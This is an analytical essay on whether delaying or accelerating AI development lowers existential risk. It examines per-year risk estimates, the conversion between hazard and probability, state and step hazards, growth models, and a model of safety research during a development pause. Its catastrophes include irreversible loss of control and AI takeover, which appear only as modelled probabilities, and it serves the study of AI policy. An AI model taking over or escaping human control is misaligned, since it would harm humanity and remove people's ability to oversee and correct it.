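# Nonlinear effects and feedback loops in speeding up or slowing down AI

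## What a per-year estimate claims

How soon AI reaches a given level of ability depends on computing power, money, research and what governments allow. People who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about whether an earlier or a later arrival would be safer. They often answer with a per-year estimate, which is the number of percentage points by which each year of delay changes the risk. Users of the estimate then multiply it by the number of years. If one year of delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by two points, multiplying implies that five years cut it by ten, which may not be true.

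The catastrophe is usually an existential one, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible loss of control over AI systems. A delay makes a given capability arrive later than on the baseline, the course of events expected without the change, and an acceleration makes it arrive earlier. A delay can help mainly by increasing readiness, the stock of safety knowledge and institutional preparation available when a dangerous capability arrives. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats safety knowledge as a stock because methods that researchers learn now continue to protect later, stronger models. Time alone does not add to the stock, so a year in which nobody does safety work leaves readiness unchanged.

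Measuring risk over time also requires a unit, the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 - e^(-H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The gap between 0.12 and 11 percent is small, but it grows quickly at higher levels of risk.

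### Some published estimates

Nick Beckstead made an early calculation in 2015, in GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, a post about the research priorities of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Beckstead started from the dangers that safe advanced AI might remove. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk had given a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100, with 5 points of that coming from advanced AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, come to about 0.165 points a year. Beckstead assumed that safe advanced AI would make these other risks negligible from the day it arrived, so each year of acceleration spares the world one year's worth of them:

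| Advanced AI arrives sooner by | Fall in other risks, in points | Rise in AI risk that would cancel the gain, as a share of its initial value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 | 3.3% |
| 5 years | 0.82 | 16.5% |
| 10 years | 1.65 | 32.9% |

Beckstead remarked that the figures for five and ten years are "just multiples" of the figure for one, which follows from the even spread. The post does not estimate how much AI risk would rise and offers only an illustration, in which twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. That reduction averages 0.125 percentage points a year, which is less than 0.165, so acceleration would make the world safer "for the average year".

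The advice depends on using an average. If twenty years of research still halve the risk, but the risk falls by the same proportion each year instead of by the same number of points, bringing AI forward by one year raises its risk from 5 percent to about 5.18 percent. That loss of 0.18 points exceeds the gain of 0.165, so the advice reverses. Beckstead acknowledged this weakness in the post, warning that the picture becomes "substantially more complicated" once the probabilities vary from year to year and calling the net effect of faster progress unclear.

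McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, directly estimated how delay affects AI risk, in order to find the arrival date for superintelligent AI that would minimise total existential risk (the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe from any source). McAleese put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if such an AI had appeared in 2022, and guessed that each year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would lower it by about one percentage point. At that pace, solving alignment would take roughly fifty years.

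The straight line is a guess about how several effects balance. McAleese expected progress to slow as the easier problems were solved, and to speed up again as the number of researchers grew and they learned more about the eventual technology. McAleese added that even if progress is uneven, "the average rate of progress will still be linear". But every path from 50 percent to zero over the same period has the same average rate, so the average can't be used to work out the fall in a particular year. A fall of one point a year is also a stranger assumption than it looks, because it means that research removes a fiftieth of the risk in the first year and half of the remaining risk in the forty-ninth.

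McAleese then compared the one point with the risk that a year of waiting adds. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese found that asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and similar existing dangers add only about 0.003 points of existential risk a year, about 1/300 of what a year of research removes. On those figures alone, humanity could wait a thousand years. But other new technologies, especially engineered pandemics, make waiting riskier, since Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI.

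Beckstead puts the risk from a year of waiting at 0.165 percentage points, and McAleese puts it at 0.003 for the standing dangers, a gap of more than fiftyfold. Most of the gap comes from how they count the danger from future technologies. Beckstead spread it evenly over the calendar, whereas McAleese treated it separately as a set of one-time transitions that may or may not come before advanced AI. Spread over a century, McAleese's 8 percent comes to 0.08 points a year, about half of Beckstead's figure.

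A model on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, uses the simplest form of the estimate. It multiplies two years of delay by two to four points a year to get four to eight points. The multiplication is not evidence for the yearly rate, and it makes the second year worth exactly as much as the first.

Other estimates give totals instead of a rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios, gives an example for the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the period lasts a year and a half and the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent. With regulation that holds companies to a limit on risk, the chance falls to around 40 percent. The group offers these numbers only "for the sake of example". Dividing the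 35-point drop by the months gained would give a rate, but it would be an average over a very large change, and part of the drop would come from the safeguards that companies adopt under such a rule, not from the extra time.

These figures are for different events. Beckstead counted extinction, McAleese counted existential catastrophe of every kind, and the AI Futures Project counted a takeover by AI. All of them estimate how a year changes risk, which is different from how much risk a society should accept to have AI a year sooner, though people quote both in percentage points per year.

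### Additivity and how it fails

Effects are additive when two changes together do exactly what the two would do separately, summed. Write V(t) for the fall in risk that a delay of t years brings about, and count an acceleration as a negative t. Additivity then requires

V(a + b) = V(a) + V(b)

for every a and b. Leaving aside mathematical oddities, only straight lines through zero satisfy this condition: V(t) = kt, where k is the per-year estimate. Whoever multiplies has therefore assumed a straight line, running through accelerations as well as delays. The formula also has no place for the date of the change or for what other people do about it, so the user has assumed that neither matters.

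The assumption of a constant rate fails most visibly over long periods. At two percentage points a year, a risk of 75 percent would reach zero after 37.5 years and then become negative, which is impossible, so the rate must change at some point. The proposals now under discussion are long enough for that change to matter. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by the time they allow for safety work: two to nine months for a leading company using its own head start, one to three years with help from the US government, and ten years with strong international cooperation. The AI Futures Project has since recommended the longest of these in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it in July as a call to slow everything down. Ten years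 is sixty times as long as two months, and there is no obvious reason to expect a rate estimated for one to hold for the other. Beckstead noted in 2015 that further years of preparation might bring increasing or diminishing returns.

Two delays of equal length can also differ in effect because they happen at different times. The AI Futures Project thinks time gained late in the takeoff period is worth more than time gained early, because haste is riskier by then and the AI systems available to help with safety research are more capable. The effect of a delay depends, too, on when other risks arrive. Beckstead gave the example of advanced AI due in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical and dangerous technology, due in 2060. Speeding up AI by a year or delaying it by five would not change the risk from the manufacturing technology, because AI would still arrive first. Delaying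 AI by eleven years would expose the world to that risk in full.

People tend to derive a per-year estimate from an imagined change in one direction and then apply it to both. Beckstead's illustration, for example, begins with twenty additional years of research and ends with an estimate of the loss from each year of acceleration. In the earlier example of a 5 percent risk that halves with every twenty years of work, a twenty-year delay lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, while a twenty-year acceleration raises it by 5. For a single year, the two changes are almost equal, at 0.170 and 0.176 points. Risk curves also leave out a practical difference. A government can end a delay early if it turns out badly, but nobody can withdraw a discovery that has brought the technology forward.

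Reactions are the hardest of the four to put into a formula. A change of pace alters what rivals, governments and investors do, and their responses alter the risk in turn. Beckstead suggested that speed may affect which country or organisation gets advanced AI first, how stable world politics is at that moment, and how much computing hardware is available. McAleese worried about hardware because a cheap and plentiful supply would let more groups build a dangerous system, including groups too poor to employ a safety team. Some reactions strengthen the case for delay. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. Reactions of either kind need not be proportional to the change, since a rival may not notice a two-month slowdown but may reorganise its whole programme around a five-year one.

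### Hazards add, probabilities do not

Even if none of these failures occurs, the percentage-point changes in probability from each year can't simply be added together. This is true even when every year of delay removes the same amount of hazard, regardless of its date or the length of the total delay, every year of acceleration adds that same amount, and nobody reacts to the change in pace.

The reason lies in the conversion formula. The chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe is e^(-H). Removing an amount d from the cumulative hazard multiplies that chance by e^d, whatever H was to begin with. The fall in the probability of catastrophe is therefore

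e^(-H) × (e^d - 1),

which depends on H. The lower the hazard already is, the more points the next removal saves.

Take the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's example. It corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. Now remove 0.2 of hazard, and then the same amount again:

| Hazard removed | Hazard left | Probability of catastrophe | Points saved by the latest step |
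|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 75.0% | |
| 0.2 | 1.186 | 69.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.986 | 62.7% | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.786 | 54.4% | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.586 | 44.4% | 10.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.386 | 32.0% | 12.3 |

The first step saves 5.5 points and the second 6.8, though both remove the same amount of hazard. Multiplying the first step's saving by five gives about 28 points, but the true saving is 43. Where catastrophe is very likely, people who avoid one danger often just meet another. As the remaining dangers shrink, avoiding any one of them is more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

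This raises the value of later years. Whether they are worth more on balance depends on whether research can keep removing the same amount of hazard each year. If each year instead removes a fixed share of the remaining hazard, the amount removed shrinks over time, which lowers the value of later years.

In the simplest case, each year removes the same amount of hazard. If the baseline risk is 75 percent and the first year lowers it by two points, that year removes 0.077 of hazard, and five such years lower the risk by 11.7 points, not 10. If the baseline is 20 percent and the first year again lowers it by two points, five such years lower it by 10.5. The conversion between hazard and probability alone therefore causes a modest error over five years at this rate, but a serious one for changes as large as the fall from 75 to 40 percent, which requires removing 0.875 of hazard.

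Two forecasters can agree about the effect of delay on hazard and still give different per-year estimates. If both think a year of delay removes 0.05 of hazard, but one starts from a risk of 75 percent and the other from 10 percent, the first will estimate that the year lowers the risk by 1.3 percentage points and the second by 4.6. They disagree only about how dangerous everything else is, but because their estimates differ by a factor of three or four, they seem to disagree about how useful delay is. Readers can't tell which kind of disagreement it is unless the estimates come with their baselines.

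### Where the estimate holds

A per-year estimate is sound as the slope of a smooth curve at one point, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For small changes, the formula above reduces to e^(-H) × d, so the points saved equal the chance of getting through times the hazard removed. The relative error from treating the curve as a straight line is about d/2. When a change removes 0.1 of hazard in all, adding up points is off by about 5 percent, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the rate itself.

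That covers many real choices. Beckstead was interested in whether a funder should support work that might bring advanced AI slightly closer, such as a series of important papers. Most decisions by a single funder, laboratory or researcher move the date by days or weeks, if at all. Someone who estimates two points a year, given a 75 percent baseline and AI arriving when they expect it, can reasonably value a month at a sixth of a point and compare that with what the same money would do elsewhere. This holds only if the month is added to or taken from that expected date and is too small a change to make any rival change course.

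## How the speed of development enters the risk

How a year of delay affects the risk depends first on where the danger comes from. State hazard builds up for as long as a given level of technology exists. Nuclear arsenals, for example, carry some chance of war every year they stand ready, even if nobody invents anything new. Step hazard, which economists also call transition risk, comes from advancing to a new level. A laboratory that makes a new virus takes the risk when it does the experiment, and postponing the experiment only delays the risk.

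AI can pose both step and state hazards. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner have modelled the two in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In slides for an economics conference (2025), they count "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as a step. But once capable models exist and many people can run them, misuse is a state hazard, because the danger lasts for as long as the safeguards stay weak.

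### Adding up the two hazards

Write v for the speed at which technology rises, in levels per year. Let s be the state hazard per year at the current level, and c the step hazard of reaching the next one. If step hazard is proportional to speed, the hazard at any moment is s + c × v. Crossing one level takes 1/v years, so the hazard accumulated on the way is

(s + c × v) × 1/v = s/v + c.

Cumulative hazard is the state hazard at each level times the time spent there, summed over all levels, plus the step hazards. Speed does not affect the total from the step hazards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which destroys civilisation. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that faster growth then means drawing balls faster, so the same total risk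 arrives sooner.

Suppose technology has three levels to cross, each taking ten years at the baseline speed. The state hazards for these levels are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.001 a year, and the steps carry risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03.

| Speed | Years in all | State hazard | Step hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 60 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 19.7% |
| Baseline | 30 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 14.8% |
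| Double | 15 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 12.2% |

Delay raises the risk here at a nearly steady rate, about 0.17 points a year between 15 and 30 years and just under 0.17 between 30 and 60. State hazard alone therefore makes a per-year estimate only slightly nonlinear, provided the extra time is spread evenly across the levels. If it isn't, the estimate depends heavily on which levels get the extra time. Ten extra years at the middle level add 0.04 of hazard, while ten at the first level add only 0.01.

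On this accounting, delay reduces the risk only if the world never takes the later steps. Someone who thinks a slower pace is safer must believe either that protection improves in the extra time or that rushing makes each step more dangerous.

### Why acceleration can lower the total

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state hazard alone. They assume that the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A, and that technology keeps rising without limit. Cumulative hazard is the area under the curve of hazard over time. Since technology passes each level exactly once, they can add up the same area level by level. A small stretch of time dt equals dA/v, so

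H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/v dA.

Speed now appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of technology levels reduces the hazard accumulated there and changes nothing elsewhere. In the extreme case, technology jumps ten years ahead and then grows as before, which removes the hazard of the ten skipped years from the total. The yearly hazard may rise after the jump because people reach a more dangerous level sooner, but they would have had to pass through that level anyway.

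The result requires the total area under the hazard curve to be finite, so the hazard must eventually fall towards zero, and fast enough. If the area is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, though a permanent one might. For example, if the hazard is 1/A, where A is the level of technology, the area is infinite when A grows in proportion to t. When A grows in proportion to t², the area is finite and civilisation has a chance of surviving. Under these assumptions, acceleration either lowers the long-run risk or leaves it unchanged.

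If permanent stagnation keeps the hazard at some positive value h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(-hT), which goes to zero as T grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the century since again, and if this happened enough times, one of those dangers would end in disaster.

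This theorem is correct for a permanent halt but is of little use in judging a temporary one. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year halt adds about one percentage point of risk, and the chance of catastrophe reaches one half only after about 690 years. At McAleese's 0.003 percentage points a year for the standing dangers, reaching one half takes some 23,000 years. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, another forum thread, argued that if the present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than passing through the peak. Under the model's assumptions, that can't be right over an infinite horizon, but it easily can be over a few centuries.

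### Richer societies and safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Technology has arguably raised it over the past century, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that hoping for a reversal may seem naive. They answer that safety is a luxury, which societies buy more of as they grow rich.

In their model a planner decides how much potential consumption to give up for safety. Technology sets the most that society could consume, A, and the planner lets it consume a fraction x of that. The hazard is

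δ = k₀ × A^α × x^β,

where k₀ is a constant. With α above zero, technology is always more dangerous if policy stays the same. With β greater than α, a society that freezes its consumption and puts all further growth into safety can bring the hazard down. They also set β above 1, so that safety spending has diminishing returns.

While society is poor, extra consumption is worth more to the planner than extra safety, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people have less use for further consumption and more to lose, so the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard falls from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that some economists find for pollution and income. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. The prospect of faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the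 planner a reason to be more careful now.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Survival has a positive probability only if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Technology must also grow fast enough. With the parameters of their simulation, if technology eventually grew only as a power of time, t^k, survival would be possible only for k above 5. At k = 4, for example, catastrophe would be certain even though technology never stopped growing.

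The simulation starts in 1949, with growth of 2 percent a year. The present hazard is set at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, and the parameters are chosen so that it peaks about 25 years from now. The probability of survival from today onward is about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. About 0.03 of that comes before the peak, and the rest builds up over the following centuries because the hazard falls by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run. A model with that timescale is a poor guide to a transition that may take a year or two.

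In the simulation, a ten-year leap skips the next ten years of the hazard curve, which removes 0.011 of hazard and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points per year of acceleration. But the leap also raises the risk of catastrophe in the first decade after it from 1.1 to 1.3 percent, because the world then faces the hazard of years eleven to twenty instead of years one to ten. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every number in the model and still give per-year estimates with opposite signs, if one counts catastrophes over the next decade and the other counts them over all time.

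The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. Sagan, Parfit and Ord have described the present as a "time of perils" that humanity will leave behind if it survives, and Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted this without defending it. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model the best argument for this view. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to decline.

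Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism. It does meet the objection as stated, since the hazard now rises with technology even when policy stays fixed. But their argument now depends on the assumption that β exceeds α, meaning that enough spending can always offset the danger. They adopt it because otherwise the hazard could fall only if consumption collapsed, and no change of speed would help. That is a good reason to study the case in which spending can offset the danger, but it isn't evidence that the assumption holds in the real world. In 2020 Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research returns diminish quickly.

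### When protection does not speed up too

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, one that brings forward everything that affects the hazard, vaccines as well as engineered viruses. They show with an example of their own how badly things can go otherwise. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k and each advance makes the world more dangerous. Protection improves on a fixed schedule that owes nothing to technology, and multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^(-2). The hazard is the product, so

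H = ∫ (1 + t)^(k-2) dt = 1/(1 - k)

from now to infinity, as long as k is below 1. They use the example only to show that the total can go from finite to infinite, but the values in between are instructive:

| k | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Raising k from 0 to 0.5 adds one unit of hazard, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three more. The total rises at a rate of 4 per unit of k at k = 0.5 and 25 at k = 0.8, and this rate grows without limit as k approaches 1. A forecaster who measured the effect of speed at k = 0.5 and extrapolated would therefore greatly underestimate the hazard at higher values.

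The risk therefore depends partly on which protections speed up with the technology and which take the same time regardless. Researchers need advanced AI models to test some safety methods, so faster progress brings those methods forward, but legislatures and treaty negotiators work at speeds that better models may hardly affect. The 2019 forum discussion contains two arguments that faster growth is worse for safety on balance. The computer scientist Wei Dai argues that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. If either is right, general growth doesn't speed up work on safe and unsafe AI equally.

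A push for AI speeds up one technology and leaves pandemic defence or arms control roughly where they were. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian politician Andrew Leigh treats the probability of extinction as depending on a stock of dangerous capability and a stock of defensive capacity. Companies capture the profits from capability, while the benefits of defence spill over to rivals and to people not yet born, so markets supply too little defence. On that view, the mix of innovation matters more than its pace. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests that if transformative AI could come soon, several years in which protective technologies advance ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

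A planner who sets safety policy well would offset much of this, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim that such a planner exists. They note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider actual policy on existential risk far from optimal, and they accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. They also say that their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

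### When haste makes each step more dangerous

Step hazard dropped out of the comparison above because it was proportional to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead make it proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. Crossing a level at speed v still takes 1/v years, so with policy fixed the hazard per level is proportional to v^(ζ-1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where every new technology is one pull of the trigger. Going faster is safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if ζ is above 1, when the hazard is convex in speed, meaning it rises more than proportionally.

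A convex hazard seems natural where developers learn from one step before taking the next, since haste leaves them less time to notice that something went wrong. It also penalises uneven progress. Suppose a laboratory has a year's worth of progress to make and a year to make it in. It can work steadily, or wait and then go fast enough to finish on the same day:

| Months of waiting | Speed afterwards | Hazard if proportional to speed | If proportional to speed squared | If proportional to speed cubed |
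|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

If the hazard rate grows with the square of the speed of development, a laboratory that pauses for half a year and then works twice as fast faces four times the hazard for half the time, which doubles the total. If a year at steady speed carries a cumulative hazard of 0.2, or an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, pausing and then catching up raises the chance to 33 percent. This assumes that the laboratory catches up completely and learns nothing useful about safety during the pause.

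A delay works better when it is spread out. If the hazard rate rises with the square of the speed of development, spreading a year's progress evenly over T years gives 1/T of the total hazard of making it steadily in one year. Taking an extra half-year removes a third of the hazard, while taking half a year less doubles it, so the acceleration adds three times as much hazard as the equal delay removes. Each further year of delay also reduces the hazard by less than the one before. The first removes half of the original hazard, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth.

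Policy can reduce the risk added by faster progress. Faster progress raises the hazard per year, which gives the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model a reason to spend more on safety, and the planner has to keep up that spending for fewer years. Once society has begun paying for safety, the value of ζ above which a brief acceleration adds risk rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ - 1), which is 5 with the parameters of their simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result, because their formula best fits safety measures that cover many experiments at the same price as one, such as testing wastewater for new pathogens. It fits protective equipment less well, since every laboratory needs its own. They don't estimate ζ for AI or for anything else, and they call the effect of acceleration on transition risk ambiguous.

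If step hazard is the only hazard, stopping permanently is the safest course, because the later steps never happen. The total hazard drops abruptly when the speed of development reaches zero. If ζ is 1, slowing down by a factor of two or a thousand doesn't change the total, but stopping permanently removes all the hazard still ahead. The effect of a permanent halt therefore can't be predicted from a rate estimated from slowdowns.

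Real technologies have state hazard as well, and then the two pull against each other. Say that a level carries a state hazard of 0.01 a year, and a step hazard of 0.04 if the world crosses it in one year, with the hazard again rising as the square of speed:

| Years taken | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
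| 4 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.104 |

The first year of delay reduces the hazard by 0.01, and the next two years raise it by the same amount. The safest duration is the square root of the ratio of step hazard to state hazard, which here is the square root of 4, or two years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this balance central to the latest version of their paper (2025). They now ask which growth rate minimises cumulative risk, and answer that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the business writer Web Smith quotes their reasoning that a convex hazard can make the safest growth rate finite, but any state hazard keeps it above zero. Smith concludes that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. That doesn't follow, because a slower pace is safer whenever the present one is above the optimum, and an optimum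 above zero may still be far below the present pace.

The safest pace depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year at AI developers' present pace carries a step hazard of 0.1, and that the yearly step hazard rises with the square of the pace. With the state hazard of 0.1 percent a year from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the safest course would be to spread that year's progress over ten years. With Beckstead's 0.165 percent it would take about eight years, and with McAleese's 0.003 percent about 58. Because the safest pace varies with the square root of the state hazard, a fiftyfold disagreement about the state hazard becomes a sevenfold disagreement about pace. If the step hazard were 0.001, the present pace would already be the safest at the simulation's state hazard, and any delay would add risk.

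## What each further month of preparation adds

A slower pace also gives safety researchers more time, and its value depends on how much they learn. Gan has modeled this for a leading AI laboratory during the takeoff period. In the model, the laboratory uses half its computing power for capability research (which produces stronger AI models), 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Accumulated safety knowledge lowers every later hazard in the same proportion, whether it comes from running an AI model or from advancing to the next one. The safety yield is the share of later hazard that one month of research removes.

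Gan's scenario borrows the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff period with a 75 percent risk at full speed. In Gan's version, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk to 40 percent. That drop implies a yield of 8.3 percent a month, so about every eight months of pause halves the later hazard.

### Where the scenario comes from

These numbers are judgments, not measurements. They come from the post in which the AI Futures Project proposed ways for the US government to slow US AI companies. The group wrote it in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development. It says it spent "the better part of a week" on the ideas.

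The post describes four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It could instead require companies to give at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish. A third option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option is a limit on risk, which the group considers the best option if competent people run it. Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's operations are, and the government might allow each company 1 percent of existential risk a month.

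The 75 and 40 percent figures illustrate this last option, with American companies staying ahead of China. If those companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. Gan simplified the regime to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual 5 percent and no growth in computing power until the pause ends. The 8.3 percent yield is the value at which that pause produces the 40 percent figure.

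### The effect of a pause

Suppose the laboratory stops advancing for d months but continues safety research, then resumes its original path at the original pace between levels. Let m be the learning per month, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of staying at the current model. Each month of learning multiplies all later hazard by e^(-m), so a yield of 8.3 percent means an m of 0.0861.

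During the pause nobody trains a stronger model, so there is no step hazard. The state hazard starts at w and falls as researchers learn, to w × e^(-mu) after u months. Over the whole pause it adds up to

w × (1 - e^(-md))/m.

After the pause, the laboratory faces the same dangers as before but with more knowledge, which multiplies each of them by e^(-md). That saves

A × (1 - e^(-md)).

Subtracting the saving from the added exposure gives Gan's formula:

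change in H = -[(1 - e^(-md))/m] × (mA - w).

The term mA - w is the net value of a month at the start of the pause, in units of hazard. If it is positive, a pause of any length lowers the risk. The term in square brackets is the length of the pause in effective months. This is less than its length in calendar months because each month of research has less hazard left to remove than the month before.

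At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so the value of a month is 0.0861 × 1.386 - 0.00235, or 0.117. Twelve months count as 7.48 effective months, so they lower H by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. Waiting itself adds only 0.018 of hazard, because the laboratory's models are still fairly weak.

A second year of pausing adds 2.7 effective months and a third adds 0.9. No pause, however long, can add more than 1/m, or 11.6 effective months. Even an endless pause would leave a risk of about 2.7 percent, from the hazard that builds up while the laboratory is paused.

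The result also depends on what the laboratory does with the computing power it frees. Gan assumes, for illustration, that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers also learn by studying models already in use. The other half is assumed to grow with the square root of the share of computing power going to safety. If the laboratory moves all the computing power for capability research to safety, the safety share rises elevenfold, but learning only slightly more than doubles. The same 12-month pause then leaves a risk of 15 percent. If the laboratory gives all its computing power to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest option, learning falls by half and the formula gives a remaining risk of 57 percent. The AI Futures Project would like to include safety research in a pause, but it worries that regulators could not tell safety research apart from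 capability research.

### Later years can be worth less or more

Assuming that each month of the pause lowers the risk by the same amount is fairly accurate within the first year. Starting from a 75 percent risk, the first month lowers it by 3.0 percentage points, the fourth by 3.1 and the twelfth by 2.6. Each month removes less hazard than the one before, but each unit of hazard removed lowers the risk by more than the last, so the two effects nearly cancel for a while.

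Each further year of preparation reduces the risk by less than the year before. If we leave out the exposure while waiting, which is small here, each year of research at the fitted yield removes 64 percent of the remaining hazard. Three successive years lower the risk from 75 percent to 39, 16 and then 6 percent, saving about 36, 23 and 10 points. The total is about 69 points, whereas multiplying the first year's saving by three would give 108.

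These diminishing returns depend partly on the starting risk. If the cumulative hazard is 5, the probability of catastrophe is 99.3 percent. The first extra year lowers it by 16 percentage points, the second by 36 and the third by 27. The table shows the reduction from each extra year for several starting risks, and the increase if the laboratory reaches the same capability with one year less of safety research.

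| Starting risk | A year lost adds | First extra year saves | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 0.7 | 16.2 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 36.1 | 22.8 | 10.0 |
| 39.3% | 36.1 | 23.1 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 30.4 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 8.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

A short extra period of preparation reduces the risk by m × H × e^(-H) per month. The hazard left to remove, H, falls as research proceeds, while the chance of getting through, e^(-H), rises. Their product is largest when H equals 1, which is a risk of 63 percent. The value of another month therefore rises until the risk falls to 63 percent and then declines, however productive the research is. Plotted against time, the risk follows an S-shaped curve, and the starting risk determines where on the curve a forecast begins.

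This also means that losing a year changes the risk by a different amount than gaining one. At a cumulative hazard of 0.5, a risk of 39 percent, losing a year adds 36 percentage points and gaining one removes 23. The imbalance grows as the starting risk falls, and at 5 percent a lost year changes the risk by more than two and a half times as much as a gained one. Above a starting risk of about 60 percent the imbalance reverses, so for people who already expect disaster, a delay lowers the risk by more than an equal acceleration raises it. People who think AI is fairly safe should care more about avoiding the loss of a year than about gaining one, and asking them only about the benefits of a delay would miss the larger effect.

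Many people think AI is fairly safe. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century, and surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 percent. At those levels, the S-curve has no steepening part left and returns diminish. Each year of delay removes a little over 60 percent of the remaining risk, so one year lowers a starting risk of 10 percent by 6 points and a starting risk of 5 percent by 3, compared with 36 points for a starting risk of 75 percent. These figures assume the yield stays at 8.3 percent a month. A forecaster may give 5 percent because safety research looks easy, or because AI looks harmless even without it, and the value of another year of research would be quite different in the two cases.

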